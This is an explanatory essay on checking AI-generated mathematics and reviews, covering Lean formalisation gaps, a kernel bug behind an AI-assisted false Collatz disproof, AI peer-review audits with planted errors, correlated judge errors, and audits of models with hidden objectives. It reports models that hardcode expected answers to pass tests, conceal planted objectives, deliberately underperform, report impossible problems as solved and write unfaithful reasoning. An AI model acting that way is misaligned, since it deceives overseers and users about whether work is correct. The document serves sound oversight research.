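4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

The first question matters for the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and in around 38 cases (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the main result.

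OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Buzzard has the impression that OpenAI published before some of the formalisations were complete. Any error here would be the reader's, for seeing "with Lean code" and assuming that Lean had checked the headline result.

An expert can often answer the first question by reading a few lines, as with the false Fermat statement. Other statements depend on long chains of definitions. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, in a collection that Google DeepMind maintains, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. Mathlib is the main library of Lean mathematics, and human experts check it. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions needed to state the theorem are in about 5,600 lines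 of AI-written code.

Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are the exceptional entries on that list. He thinks the proof by Axiom's system is the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes. If the code defined the wrong group in place of a sporadic one, the real group would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But a definition loose enough to let extra groups onto the list would make the theorem easier to prove. Such an error would be hard to detect, because only someone who reads the definitions can rule it out.

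A mistake in a definition can also spread to later proofs that build on that definition. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) favour a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean but oppose doing it as fast as possible, because they think a careless effort would probably do lasting damage.

Compiling the code can require a more powerful computer than an individual owns. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

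Code can also compile without proving anything. Lean's keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and a programmer can add any claim as an axiom. For suspicious code, the Lean Language Reference recommends Comparator, a tool that compares the submitted theorem with a trusted copy of the statement and checks which axioms the proof uses.

Buzzard writes that many of OpenAI's papers have not yet been through all of these tests, though he has no reason to expect failures. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, which is an ordinary wrong answer rather than a category error. None of the three had Lean code, which is weak evidence that the formalised papers are safer. Even if withdrawals had nothing to do with formalisation, all three would lack Lean code about 17% of the time (0.55³), and more often if they depended on the same mistake.

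### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026 a bug in Lean's kernel allowed a false theorem to pass. The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture on 25 July, which he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry", and the kernel accepted it.

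Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Every statement follows from a contradiction, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report.

The kernel had failed to check some types. The definition of a new type can include unused parameters. In one complicated case, the kernel dropped these parameters before checking them, so an expression of the wrong type could go unchecked. Such an expression is the formal counterpart of a category error in the strict sense. Lean's ordinary interface would have caught it, but the disproof's definition went directly to the kernel.

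The disproof also passed Nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Nanoda did check the parameters, but the version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed. The expression in the unchecked place happened to be one that this old version accepted. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of Nanoda's bug.

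In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who created the proof assistant Isabelle, argues that Lean's kernel does too much. Other systems build recursive definitions out of a few simple rules, so a mistake in the code that builds them cannot produce a false theorem. Paulson also compares an independent checker to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that breaks down along with the first. He knew of no case in which such a checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed.

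Two days later, de Moura reported the kind of cases Paulson had asked for. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found more programming mistakes, all of which Nanoda caught. These came from a deliberate search, not from a published proof, but they show that a second checker can help. Checkers with a common origin can miss the same errors, as Polya's proofreaders can. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design.

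*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four extra kernels that now come with Lean. Under heavy human supervision, Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that con-leche can never accept a contradiction if the set theory behind the proof is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, and bugs could remain in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. The developers therefore produced a Rust version, which is unlikely to have the same bugs. De Moura adds that the current method of rechecking with outside kernels doesn't scale to the largest projects, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines.

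Gopinathan's report came quickly, but a disproof of Collatz is bound to attract attention. The same trick might have gone unnoticed for much longer if it had been used to prove an unremarkable lemma. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* announces a wager that within a year, an AI-written Lean proof will pass Comparator and survive at least 48 hours of discussion by experienced Lean programmers before anyone finds the flaw. The wager covers both kernel bugs and subtly wrong statements. Checking a proof with extra kernels helps only with the bugs, since every kernel would accept a proof of the swapped version of the extreme value theorem.

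### When the written proof is not the checked proof

Even if the formal theorem is the intended one, its Lean proof may differ from the proof in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, start with a small example. Let

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1.

The theorem is that *p*(*x*) ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1. The written proof factorises *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and concludes that it cannot be negative because both factors are non-negative. The theorem is true, but the proof has two errors. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), which gives *p*(0) = 1, whereas the proof's factorisation gives −1. The proof also treats *x* − 1 as non-negative, but it is negative for every *x* below 1.

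When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation. A student who checked only whether Lean accepted the proof would conclude that the original argument was sound.

In a second example, the written proof was correct, but the Lean proof took a different route. The theorem was that if *A* is a symmetric matrix, the diagonal entries of *A*² have a non-negative sum. The written proof first changed coordinates to make *A* diagonal. The Lean proof instead used the fact that this sum equals the sum of the squares of all the entries of *A*.

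Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's Navier-Stokes paper with its Lean code. One lemma in the paper concerns a smooth, periodic function *F* of two variables. An operator *N* differentiates a function along a fixed direction, and *N*⁻¹ undoes this. Write ‖*G*‖ᵣ for the largest size that *G* and its derivatives up to order *r* ever reach. The two bounds are:

| Source | Bound |
|---|---|
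| Paper | ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C* ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄ |
| Lean code | ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K* ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅ |

The paper's bound on the result uses four extra derivatives of *F*, and the bound in the Lean code uses five. Since ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄ is never larger than ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅, the paper's bound implies one like Lean's but not the reverse, so the lemma that Lean checked is weaker than the one in print.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. A periodic function is a sum of waves. If the derivatives of *F* up to order *m* + 4 are bounded, its wave of frequency *k* has size at most about |*k*|^−(*m*+4). Undoing *N* can multiply this by |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives multiplies it by |*k*|^*m*, which leaves |*k*|⁻³. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near *r* is roughly proportional to *r*, so the total is roughly the sum of *r* × *r*⁻³ = 1/*r*², which is finite. The Lean proof uses one more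 derivative and adds up terms of size |*k*|⁻⁴.

Bastounis and colleagues describe a second mismatch, in an estimate of the fluid's pressure. The paper's bound depends on one measure of how much two solutions differ, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies in space. The two proofs use different inequalities.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof contains a mistake. They argue that the written proof deserves the same peer review as any other. OpenAI describes the code as a formalisation of the paper's results, which is accurate for the main theorem but not for this lemma as printed. Anyone who used the four-derivative bound in other work, believing that Lean had checked it, would be relying on the paper alone.

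The inference "Lean accepted the code, so the argument in the paper is right" is a category error in the loose sense, because it treats a check of the formal argument as a check of the written one. The mistake is easy to make because the two arguments share a title and a conclusion. Buzzard's four questions would not expose it, since they cover whether the theorem is the intended one and whether the code proves it, but not whether the code follows the paper.

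Bastounis and colleagues explain why we should expect such mismatches. An AI system revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, and nothing in this process rewards staying close to the original argument. If that argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by abandoning it. Even if the Lean proof were translated back into English, someone would still have to compare the translation with the paper.

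### A limit on faithful translation

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no method can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Some texts are ambiguous in a way that only a hard calculation could resolve. Suppose a text defines *n* as the number of steps a certain program takes before it stops. If the program never stops, the text has defined nothing. To know whether it stops, a translator would have to solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case.

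Bastounis and colleagues measure the difficulty of resolving ambiguities in mathematical text with the Solvability Complexity Index, which counts how many nested limits a method needs to reach the right answer. The halting problem has an index of 1. You can run the program for longer and longer and keep answering "it never stops" until it does. Your answers eventually settle on the truth, though you may never know that they have settled. Deciding whether a program stops on every possible input takes two limits. They say the index for resolving ambiguities is infinite, meaning that no fixed number of limits is enough for all texts.

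The result depends on the premise that a faithful translator has to resolve such ambiguities, which is questionable because a translator could keep the ambiguity by writing "if the program stops, let *n* be the number of steps". The result also applies only to a method that must work on every possible text. Human translators presumably face the same limit, and they manage because few papers define numbers in this way. The result therefore gives no reason to think that any particular mistranslation is undetectable, and it doesn't show how often translations fail in practice.

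### How often translations change the meaning

Three benchmarks from 2026 measure how often models change the meaning of mathematics when they translate it into Lean, and each detects the change in a different way.

In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 correct steps from solutions to mathematics problems and had a model change each one slightly to make it false. Eight systems then translated both versions into formal statements, and a separate program tried to prove or refute each translation. The translator has introduced an error if a correct step becomes a false statement, and has removed one if a false step becomes a true statement. Cornish and colleagues call the removal of an error "silent correction".

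Their summary figure is the share of all translations that either fail in one of these ways or produce no usable code. Suppose a system receives 100 correct steps and 100 false ones. It turns 5 of the correct steps into false statements and 30 of the false steps into true ones, and produces unusable code for 20 others. The figure is then 55/200, or 27.5%. This is a lower bound, because the test does not detect translations that keep the truth value but change the subject. A system that translated every correct step as "0 = 0" and every false one as "0 = 1" would get a perfect score.

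All four specialised translators often corrected errors silently, and Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, did so most often on the three harder sets of problems. When a simple rule, such as changing the last number in a step, planted the errors instead of a model, Goedel turned 9 to 11 percentage points more of the false steps in those sets into provable statements. Cornish and colleagues suggest that the silent corrections are a side effect of training the systems to produce correct Lean proofs. Four larger general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrected errors much less often.

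A translator that silently corrects a false statement when putting it into Lean acts like Davidson's charitable listener, who hears "yawl" and understands "ketch". This does no harm to someone who wants a true theorem. But it defeats the purpose when a company uses Lean to check a model's chain of thought, because Lean would check the corrected step and the false one would be reported as verified.

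One of these corrections contains a category error in the loose sense. A step began from 3ˣ = 5, and the planted error changed a correct 45 in the conclusion to 51. The translator Kimina treated *x* as a real number in the correct version but as a natural number in the false one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, including the 51. Lean's type checker accepted both versions because each is a well-formed statement about some kind of number.

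Mohammad and Sheikh test a translation by generating statements that should follow from the original sentence, or that should imply it, and checking in Lean whether the translation has the same relations to them. In one case, the original was that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there, and the translation left out "closed". The function 1/*x* exposed the omission because it is continuous but not uniformly continuous on the open interval from 0 to 1.

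They compared this method with simpler checks, using translations they had altered by fixed rules. Each check wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of the faithful translations.

| Check | Altered translations caught | Changes of type caught |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's type checker | 11% | 31% |
| Searching for a proof | 41% | 18% |
| A language model as judge | 63% | 42% |
| Testing consequences | 90% | 66% |

Changes of type, the closest to category errors, were the hardest for both the model judge and the consequence tests to detect. Two experts independently labelled a set of real translations, in which a leading translator changed the meaning 19.4% of the time. Using the consequence tests to choose among four candidate translations and to prompt for repairs cut this rate to 10.3%.

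Mohammad and Sheikh give an example that their main method missed. The original statement was that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective, and the translation replaced the group with a different kind of object, a monoid. A monoid is like a group except that its operation can't always be undone, and the kernel here is the set of elements that the map sends to the identity. Mohammad and Sheikh treat the change as a harmless difference of convention, but it turns a true theorem into a false one. For example, strings of the letters *a* and *b* form a monoid when joined end to end. The map from each string to its length has a trivial kernel, because only the empty string has length 0, but it is not injective, because "*a*" and "*b*" both have length 1. A separate test that compares types did flag the mismatch.

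*MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest rates of faithful translation. Its dataset contains about 52,000 theorems, definitions, proofs, examples and exercises from 103 graduate textbooks. The table shows how some of the systems did on statements of theorems, examples and exercises.

| System | Translations that compiled | Share of those judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Kimina 7B | 27.3% | 8.4% |
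| Herald 7B | 11.8% | 12.7% |
| Goedel 8B | 20.3% | 34.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without examples | 14.3% | 47.6% |
| ReForm 8B | 19.0% | 48.4% |

Kimina's translations compiled most often but were faithful least often, so compilation is a poor guide to whether a translation preserves the original meaning. The material is harder than in the other two benchmarks because many of the textbook concepts do not yet exist in Mathlib, and the translator has to define them first. The models tested are also fairly small open models, and the leading systems of late 2026 would probably do better.

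The faithfulness figures are also rough, because a language model judged the translations. It classified about 75% of the statements correctly on a human-labelled sample. A judge that erred a quarter of the time in both directions would approve at least 25% of any set of translations, however bad, so it must have rejected Kimina's unfaithful ones more reliably than that. For ReForm, the true share of faithful translations could be well above or below 48.4%.

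## Reviews by other models and audits with planted errors

Researchers often use one language model to check another's work, as *MathAtlas* did with its translations. To measure how many errors the reviewing model misses, they need to know how many the work contains, and the simplest way to know is to plant them.

If an editor adds 100 errors to a set of papers and a model finds 80 of them, its detection rate for planted errors is 80%. Nobody can calculate the rate for the errors already in the papers, because nobody knows how many there are. Capture-recapture only estimates the total and leaves out any error that no reviewer can see, whereas a planted error is counted even if every reviewer misses it.

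Planted errors can also help estimate the number of natural ones. If a model finds 80% of the planted errors and also finds 40 errors that the editor didn't plant, the papers probably contained about 40 / 0.8 = 50 natural errors, of which the model missed about 10. This assumes that natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, which is often doubtful.

A reviewer that objected to every sentence would find every planted error, so a detection rate means little without a false alarm rate. To measure false alarms, researchers also need to test the reviewer on copies without the planted errors or have someone check its objections.

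### OpenAI's critic models

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early large study of this kind, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also ran a model critic on each edited program three times, and were supposed to keep a bug only if the critic missed it at least once.

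ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained mainly on planted bugs, then reviewed the programs. Both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and also because they sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved.

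The models invented many more faults than the people did. CriticGPT invented fewer than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still call its rate "quite high". Mixed teams, in which a contractor edited CriticGPT's comments, invented fewer faults than CriticGPT alone. On bugs that had occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code, their reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's and much more complete than those of people working alone.

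A longer list of objections is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an imaginary one. OpenAI describes the same trade-off in a later code reviewer, which developers can instruct to report either only the most certain and critical problems or as many problems as possible.

One of the natural bugs was a category error in the loose sense. A program was supposed to open files only if they were inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so a file in a folder called "/safedir2" would also pass. The code treated a fact about how a path is spelled as a fact about where a file is. CriticGPT pointed out the bug, though it exaggerated other problems in the same program.

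McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer and the criticism, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second raters who saw no criticism marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is a little unfair because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Still, CriticGPT found errors that the first rater had missed, mostly in tasks that didn't involve code.

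An early critic did much worse on programs for difficult coding contests. The researchers sampled solutions from ChatGPT until they had one that worked and one that didn't, then asked contractors to say which was which. The critic's comments did not help the contractors significantly. The faulty programs contained ChatGPT's own mistakes on problems it could rarely solve. Compared with bugs that a contractor adds to a working program, these mistakes are probably closer to the errors that matter most.

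### Errors planted in scientific papers

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. They made four copies of each preprint and left one clean. Each of the others usually contained four errors: one in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in the description of a cited work, and one more general error, such as a conflict between the methods and the results.

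The table shows, for some of the reviewers, the share of planted errors each one found. The false alarm rate is the share of a reviewer's objections to the clean copies that a panel of models judged clearly wrong, with computer checks for numbers and mathematics. The short prompt was just a request for a referee report. The long prompt was almost 6,000 words and included instructions on what errors to look for and how.

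| Reviewer | Astrophysics: found | False alarms | Machine learning: found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 8.7% | 63.9% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 3.4% | 81.1% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7% | 1.0% | 43.9% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3% | 5.2% | 72.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9% | 7.0% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
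| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37.3% | 5.6% | 51.1% | 22.7% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 2.8% | 76.7% | 4.0% |

Most users write something like the short prompt, so they may get much less checking than the model can do. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found a similar effect with two older models. Telling them to verify the manuscript raised their detection rate on 145 errors from 12.1% to 22.2%.

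Skepthical is Zubeldia and colleagues' own system. It combines models from three companies, runs code to check numbers, and has to open the cited papers before judging what an author says about them. In astrophysics it found 47% of the citation errors, and no other system found more than 27%. The coding agent Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers too, but never did.

Some of the planted errors resemble strict category errors. The most blatant mathematical ones included dimensional errors, such as an equation that sets a length equal to a time. On average, the capable reviewers found 59% of the blatant mathematical errors in astrophysics and 64% in machine learning. Neither figure covers dimensional errors alone, but both are surprisingly low for mistakes designed to be obvious. Objections to the mathematics were also the least trustworthy, with 30% of them clearly wrong in astrophysics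 and 67% in machine learning.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, in which Litvak had deleted something a careful reviewer should ask for. From one paper, he removed the statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion, and no system asked whether they had.

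This seems to conflict with the evidence that models notice missing information more readily than errors, but the omissions differ. A maths problem can't be solved if a price it depends on is missing, while a paper with no disclosure statement still reads as complete. A table that gives a mean region of 2.4 also reads as complete without the list of region codes.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. The eleven systems on his leaderboard made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, so an editor who wanted all 93 errors would have to read about 364 comments per paper, many of them presumably duplicates or mistakes.

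Detection rates depend heavily on which errors researchers plant. The models found Litvak's first set so easily that he had to replace it. By contrast, *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a best detection rate of 27% on 115 papers that each contained one faulty finding, result or conclusion. Some of the missed errors reversed cause and effect, which makes them wrong answers rather than category errors. The system also listed some errors in its working notes but left them out of the final review. Similarly, some models identified an engineering problem as impossible but still reported it as solved.

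### The first wrong step

A reviewer should be able to say where an argument goes wrong. Suppose a six-step solution works out the cost of fencing a field. Step 2 calculates the area instead of the perimeter, a category error in the loose sense, and the remaining steps correctly work out a cost from that number. A reviewer who objects only to the price in step 6 is right to reject the solution but hasn't found the mistake.

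*FaithSieve* (2026) distinguishes two scores. Binary accuracy is how often a reviewer correctly classifies proofs as valid or invalid. Exact accuracy also requires it to identify the first wrong step in each invalid proof. A reviewer can have high binary accuracy and low exact accuracy if it often rejects invalid proofs without correctly identifying the first wrong step.

Knowing the correct final answer helps a reviewer catch only some errors. A reviewer who knows that a fence should be 40 metres long will question an answer of 96 metres. But a solution can reach the right answer through a false step, and *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) warns the models it tests on physics problems about this.

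Human graders of competition proofs also give partial credit. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and altered them so that they should lose a certain number of points. Experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The researchers compared the grades using a version of Cohen's κ that penalises large differences most and again gives 1 for perfect agreement.

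| Graders | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two experts with each other | 0.76 |
| Models with experts, given a correct solution and a marking scheme | below 0.70 |
| Best model with experts, given neither | 0.53 |

The last row is closest to ordinary use, since someone who asks a model to check a new argument has no correct version to give it. Ospanov and colleagues also report that, even with a correct solution and a marking scheme, on average Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.35 points too many and Kimi K2.5 gave 2.24 too many, while DeepSeek V4 Flash gave 0.69 too few. A grade that is too high usually means the grader missed an error or underestimated it.

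Models can also be too strict. *LemmaBench* (2026), which uses models to judge proofs of research-level lemmas, notes that the models tend to reject proofs for imprecisions that a mathematician would ignore. A user who gets many such objections may start to skip them and miss an important one.

### When reviewers share a blind spot

Adding a second reviewer helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, the two together miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they miss the same errors, the two together still miss 20%.

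Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of the errors and their misses have correlation *φ*, together they miss

*m*² + *φm*(1 − *m*).

| Correlation | Errors both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 40 |
| 0.39 | 102 |
| 1 (same blind spots) | 200 |

The middle row uses a measured correlation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula turns this into the number of independent judges that would be worth as much as the panel:

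*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

The nine judges were about as useful as two independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

Some of these may not be real errors. The study treated the answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators as correct, and Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree. If all nine models read an ambiguous sentence in the same reasonable way but most annotators read it differently, the study counts the models' answer as a shared mistake.

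*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice exam questions. On one set of questions with four options, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. At the extreme, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A user who chose these two reviewers for variety would gain little from the second.

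The 33% baseline is probably too low, because exam writers include wrong options that look right. Mistakes in the answer key would also exaggerate the agreement, particularly among accurate models, which would agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong.

A model that reviews another's answers can miss errors they share. Kim and colleagues used some models' answers as the key for grading others. A judge marked a wrong answer correct if it had given the same answer itself, so judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They also underrated better models, because they marked down correct answers to questions they had got wrong.

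Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, remove this effect with the measure

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Say that two models each answer 80% of questions correctly and that every question has five options. If the models were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and both would choose the same wrong option 0.2 × 0.2 × ¼ = 1% of the time, so the expected agreement is 65%. If they actually agree on 79% of the questions, their similarity is 0.14 / 0.35 = 0.4. (The full version uses the probability a model gives to each option instead of only its final choice.)

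Goel and colleagues asked nine language models to mark open-ended answers from other models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, above the more accurate Llama 3.1-70B.

In a comparison of 130 models, mistakes became more similar as accuracy rose. If that continues, review by a second model will catch fewer additional errors just as errors become harder for people to find. However, the similarity scores all come from multiple-choice tests, which leave much less room for reviewers to differ than written arguments do, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

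Results from reviews of scientific papers are more encouraging. Zubeldia and colleagues compared six groups of reviewers and found that the correlation between the planted errors any two groups detected ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. For Skepthical and Claude Code, it was close to zero for errors in citations and numbers, probably because one opened the cited papers and the other wrote its own code to check the numbers. This suggests choosing reviewers that check in different ways, not just ones from different companies.

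Litvak's reviewers also found more errors together than the best one did alone, while Kohli's judges gained almost nothing from being combined. This is partly because one reviewer is enough to find an error, whereas a panel needs a majority to reach a correct verdict. But when any one reviewer's objection is accepted, the false alarms add up too.

Even in Litvak's study, the reviewers were far from independent. If his eleven systems had missed errors independently, about one error in 6,500 would have got past all of them (the product of their miss rates), but seven in 100 did. Some of the systems were versions of the same model, and errors that are hard for one reviewer to catch tend to be hard for others.

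None of these studies counted category errors separately. Misreadings of p-values are common in the human writing that models learn from, so different models may well share this error. If one model reports a p-value of 0.03 as a 3% probability that a drug has no effect, a second model that learned the same confusion would approve the claim.

### Hidden behaviours planted in whole models

Researchers can also plant a flaw in a model itself and ask auditors to find it. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described one such test in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They had trained a model to pursue and conceal the objective of exploiting its reward system. Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. How much access auditors have to a model can make a large difference. In another test that year, auditors who could only chat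 with the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

Human teams can't repeat a test once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used a model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor in *AuditBench* and created 56 models for it to investigate. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or praising the work of Anthropic's researchers but treating everyone else normally.

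They planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. They also used a weaker and a stronger method to train the models not to reveal it, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

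The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% of the time with the best additional tool. That tool used another model to write many varied openings for texts, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined a model's internals helped with some models, but the best of them did worse than the best text-only tools.

The auditor's success depended as much on how the models were trained as on which tools it used. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned from documents and received the weaker concealment training, but only 22.2% of the time with models that had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training. No tool helped much with the second group.

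The scoring behind these rates was lenient, because nine of the auditor's ten guesses could be wrong without affecting its score. A developer auditing a new model would have to investigate all ten guesses and wouldn't know whether there was anything to find.

The auditor didn't always guess correctly, even with useful evidence. One model passed impossible programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code. A tool that reads the model's internal activity pointed to programming problems and the format of their inputs and outputs, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

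### Why natural errors may be harder to find

A planted error usually conflicts with the text around it. If someone changes the mean region code from 2.4 to 2.7 in one table, a reviewer can notice that the abstract still gives 2.4. But an author who treats region codes as quantities will do so throughout, so the table, abstract and conclusion will agree, and the reviewer can't find this category error by comparing them.

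There is some direct evidence that models handle planted errors better than natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes small models trained to recognise and correct planted errors in simple tasks such as multiplication. For two of the model families, performance was more than 40 percentage points worse on the errors the models made themselves. If the reviewer that found 80% of planted errors finds only 40% of natural ones, the 40 natural errors it found would imply a total of 100. It would then have missed 60 errors, rather than the 10 implied by the 80% rate.

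The size of the gap for expert reviewers is hard to check because researchers can study only the natural errors that someone has found. In McAleese and colleagues' study, people caught natural bugs more easily than planted ones, but the study included only natural bugs that a person had already caught. CriticGPT learned to leave out several types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

An audit with planted errors can include mistakes that its reviewers can't see, but only if its designers recognise them as mistakes. If everyone involved misread p-values, nobody would think to plant that misreading, and the unaltered papers, which are marked clean, might already contain it.

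Audits that plant behaviours in whole models have a similar limitation. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant a behaviour leaves traces, which can make the model easier to audit than one whose faults developed gradually during ordinary training.

Conceptual errors may also require different tools from hidden objectives. Before the concealment training, many of the *AuditBench* models readily described their hidden behaviour when asked, so the auditor's job was to extract information that was already in the model. A model that has learned the wrong meaning of "p-value" may contain no information that would reveal the error. It would give the same wrong explanation when asked directly, and a tool that made it more honest would not change the answer.

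Planting a misconception in a model instead of a secret would more closely test whether auditors can detect category errors. Researchers could train the model on documents that consistently treat numeric codes as quantities, or p-values as probabilities of hypotheses, and ask auditors to identify which concept it misuses. The auditors would need to understand that concept better than the model does, which isn't necessary for discovering that a model flatters its users.

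## Comparing a model's written reasoning with its internal computation

If a model reports a mean region of 2.4, a reader might catch the category error if the chain of thought includes "the regions run from 1 to 4, so add them up and divide by the number of rows". But the chain of thought helps only if it describes the steps that produced the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues use the term "faithfulness" for the extent to which it does.

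A chain of thought can faithfully report a mistake, such as averaging region codes as if they were quantities. A model can also write good reasoning that played no part in producing its answer, which makes the chain of thought unfaithful.

### Edits and hints

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought is faithful by editing it and checking whether the answer changes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes a 2023 test in which Lanham and colleagues cut some chains short and put mistakes into others. They found that models could still reach the correct answer. The text may have played no part in the answer, or the model may have used the text and corrected the mistake without writing the correction. In both cases, a reader can't tell from the text how the model reached its answer.

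Another test adds a hint to the question. Suppose a model answers B to an exam question, but answers C when the user remarks that the answer is probably C. If this happens reliably, the remark caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. The test measures how often the model mentions the hint when the hint changes its answer. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed that models could use a chain of thought to justify answers that came from superficial cues in the prompt.

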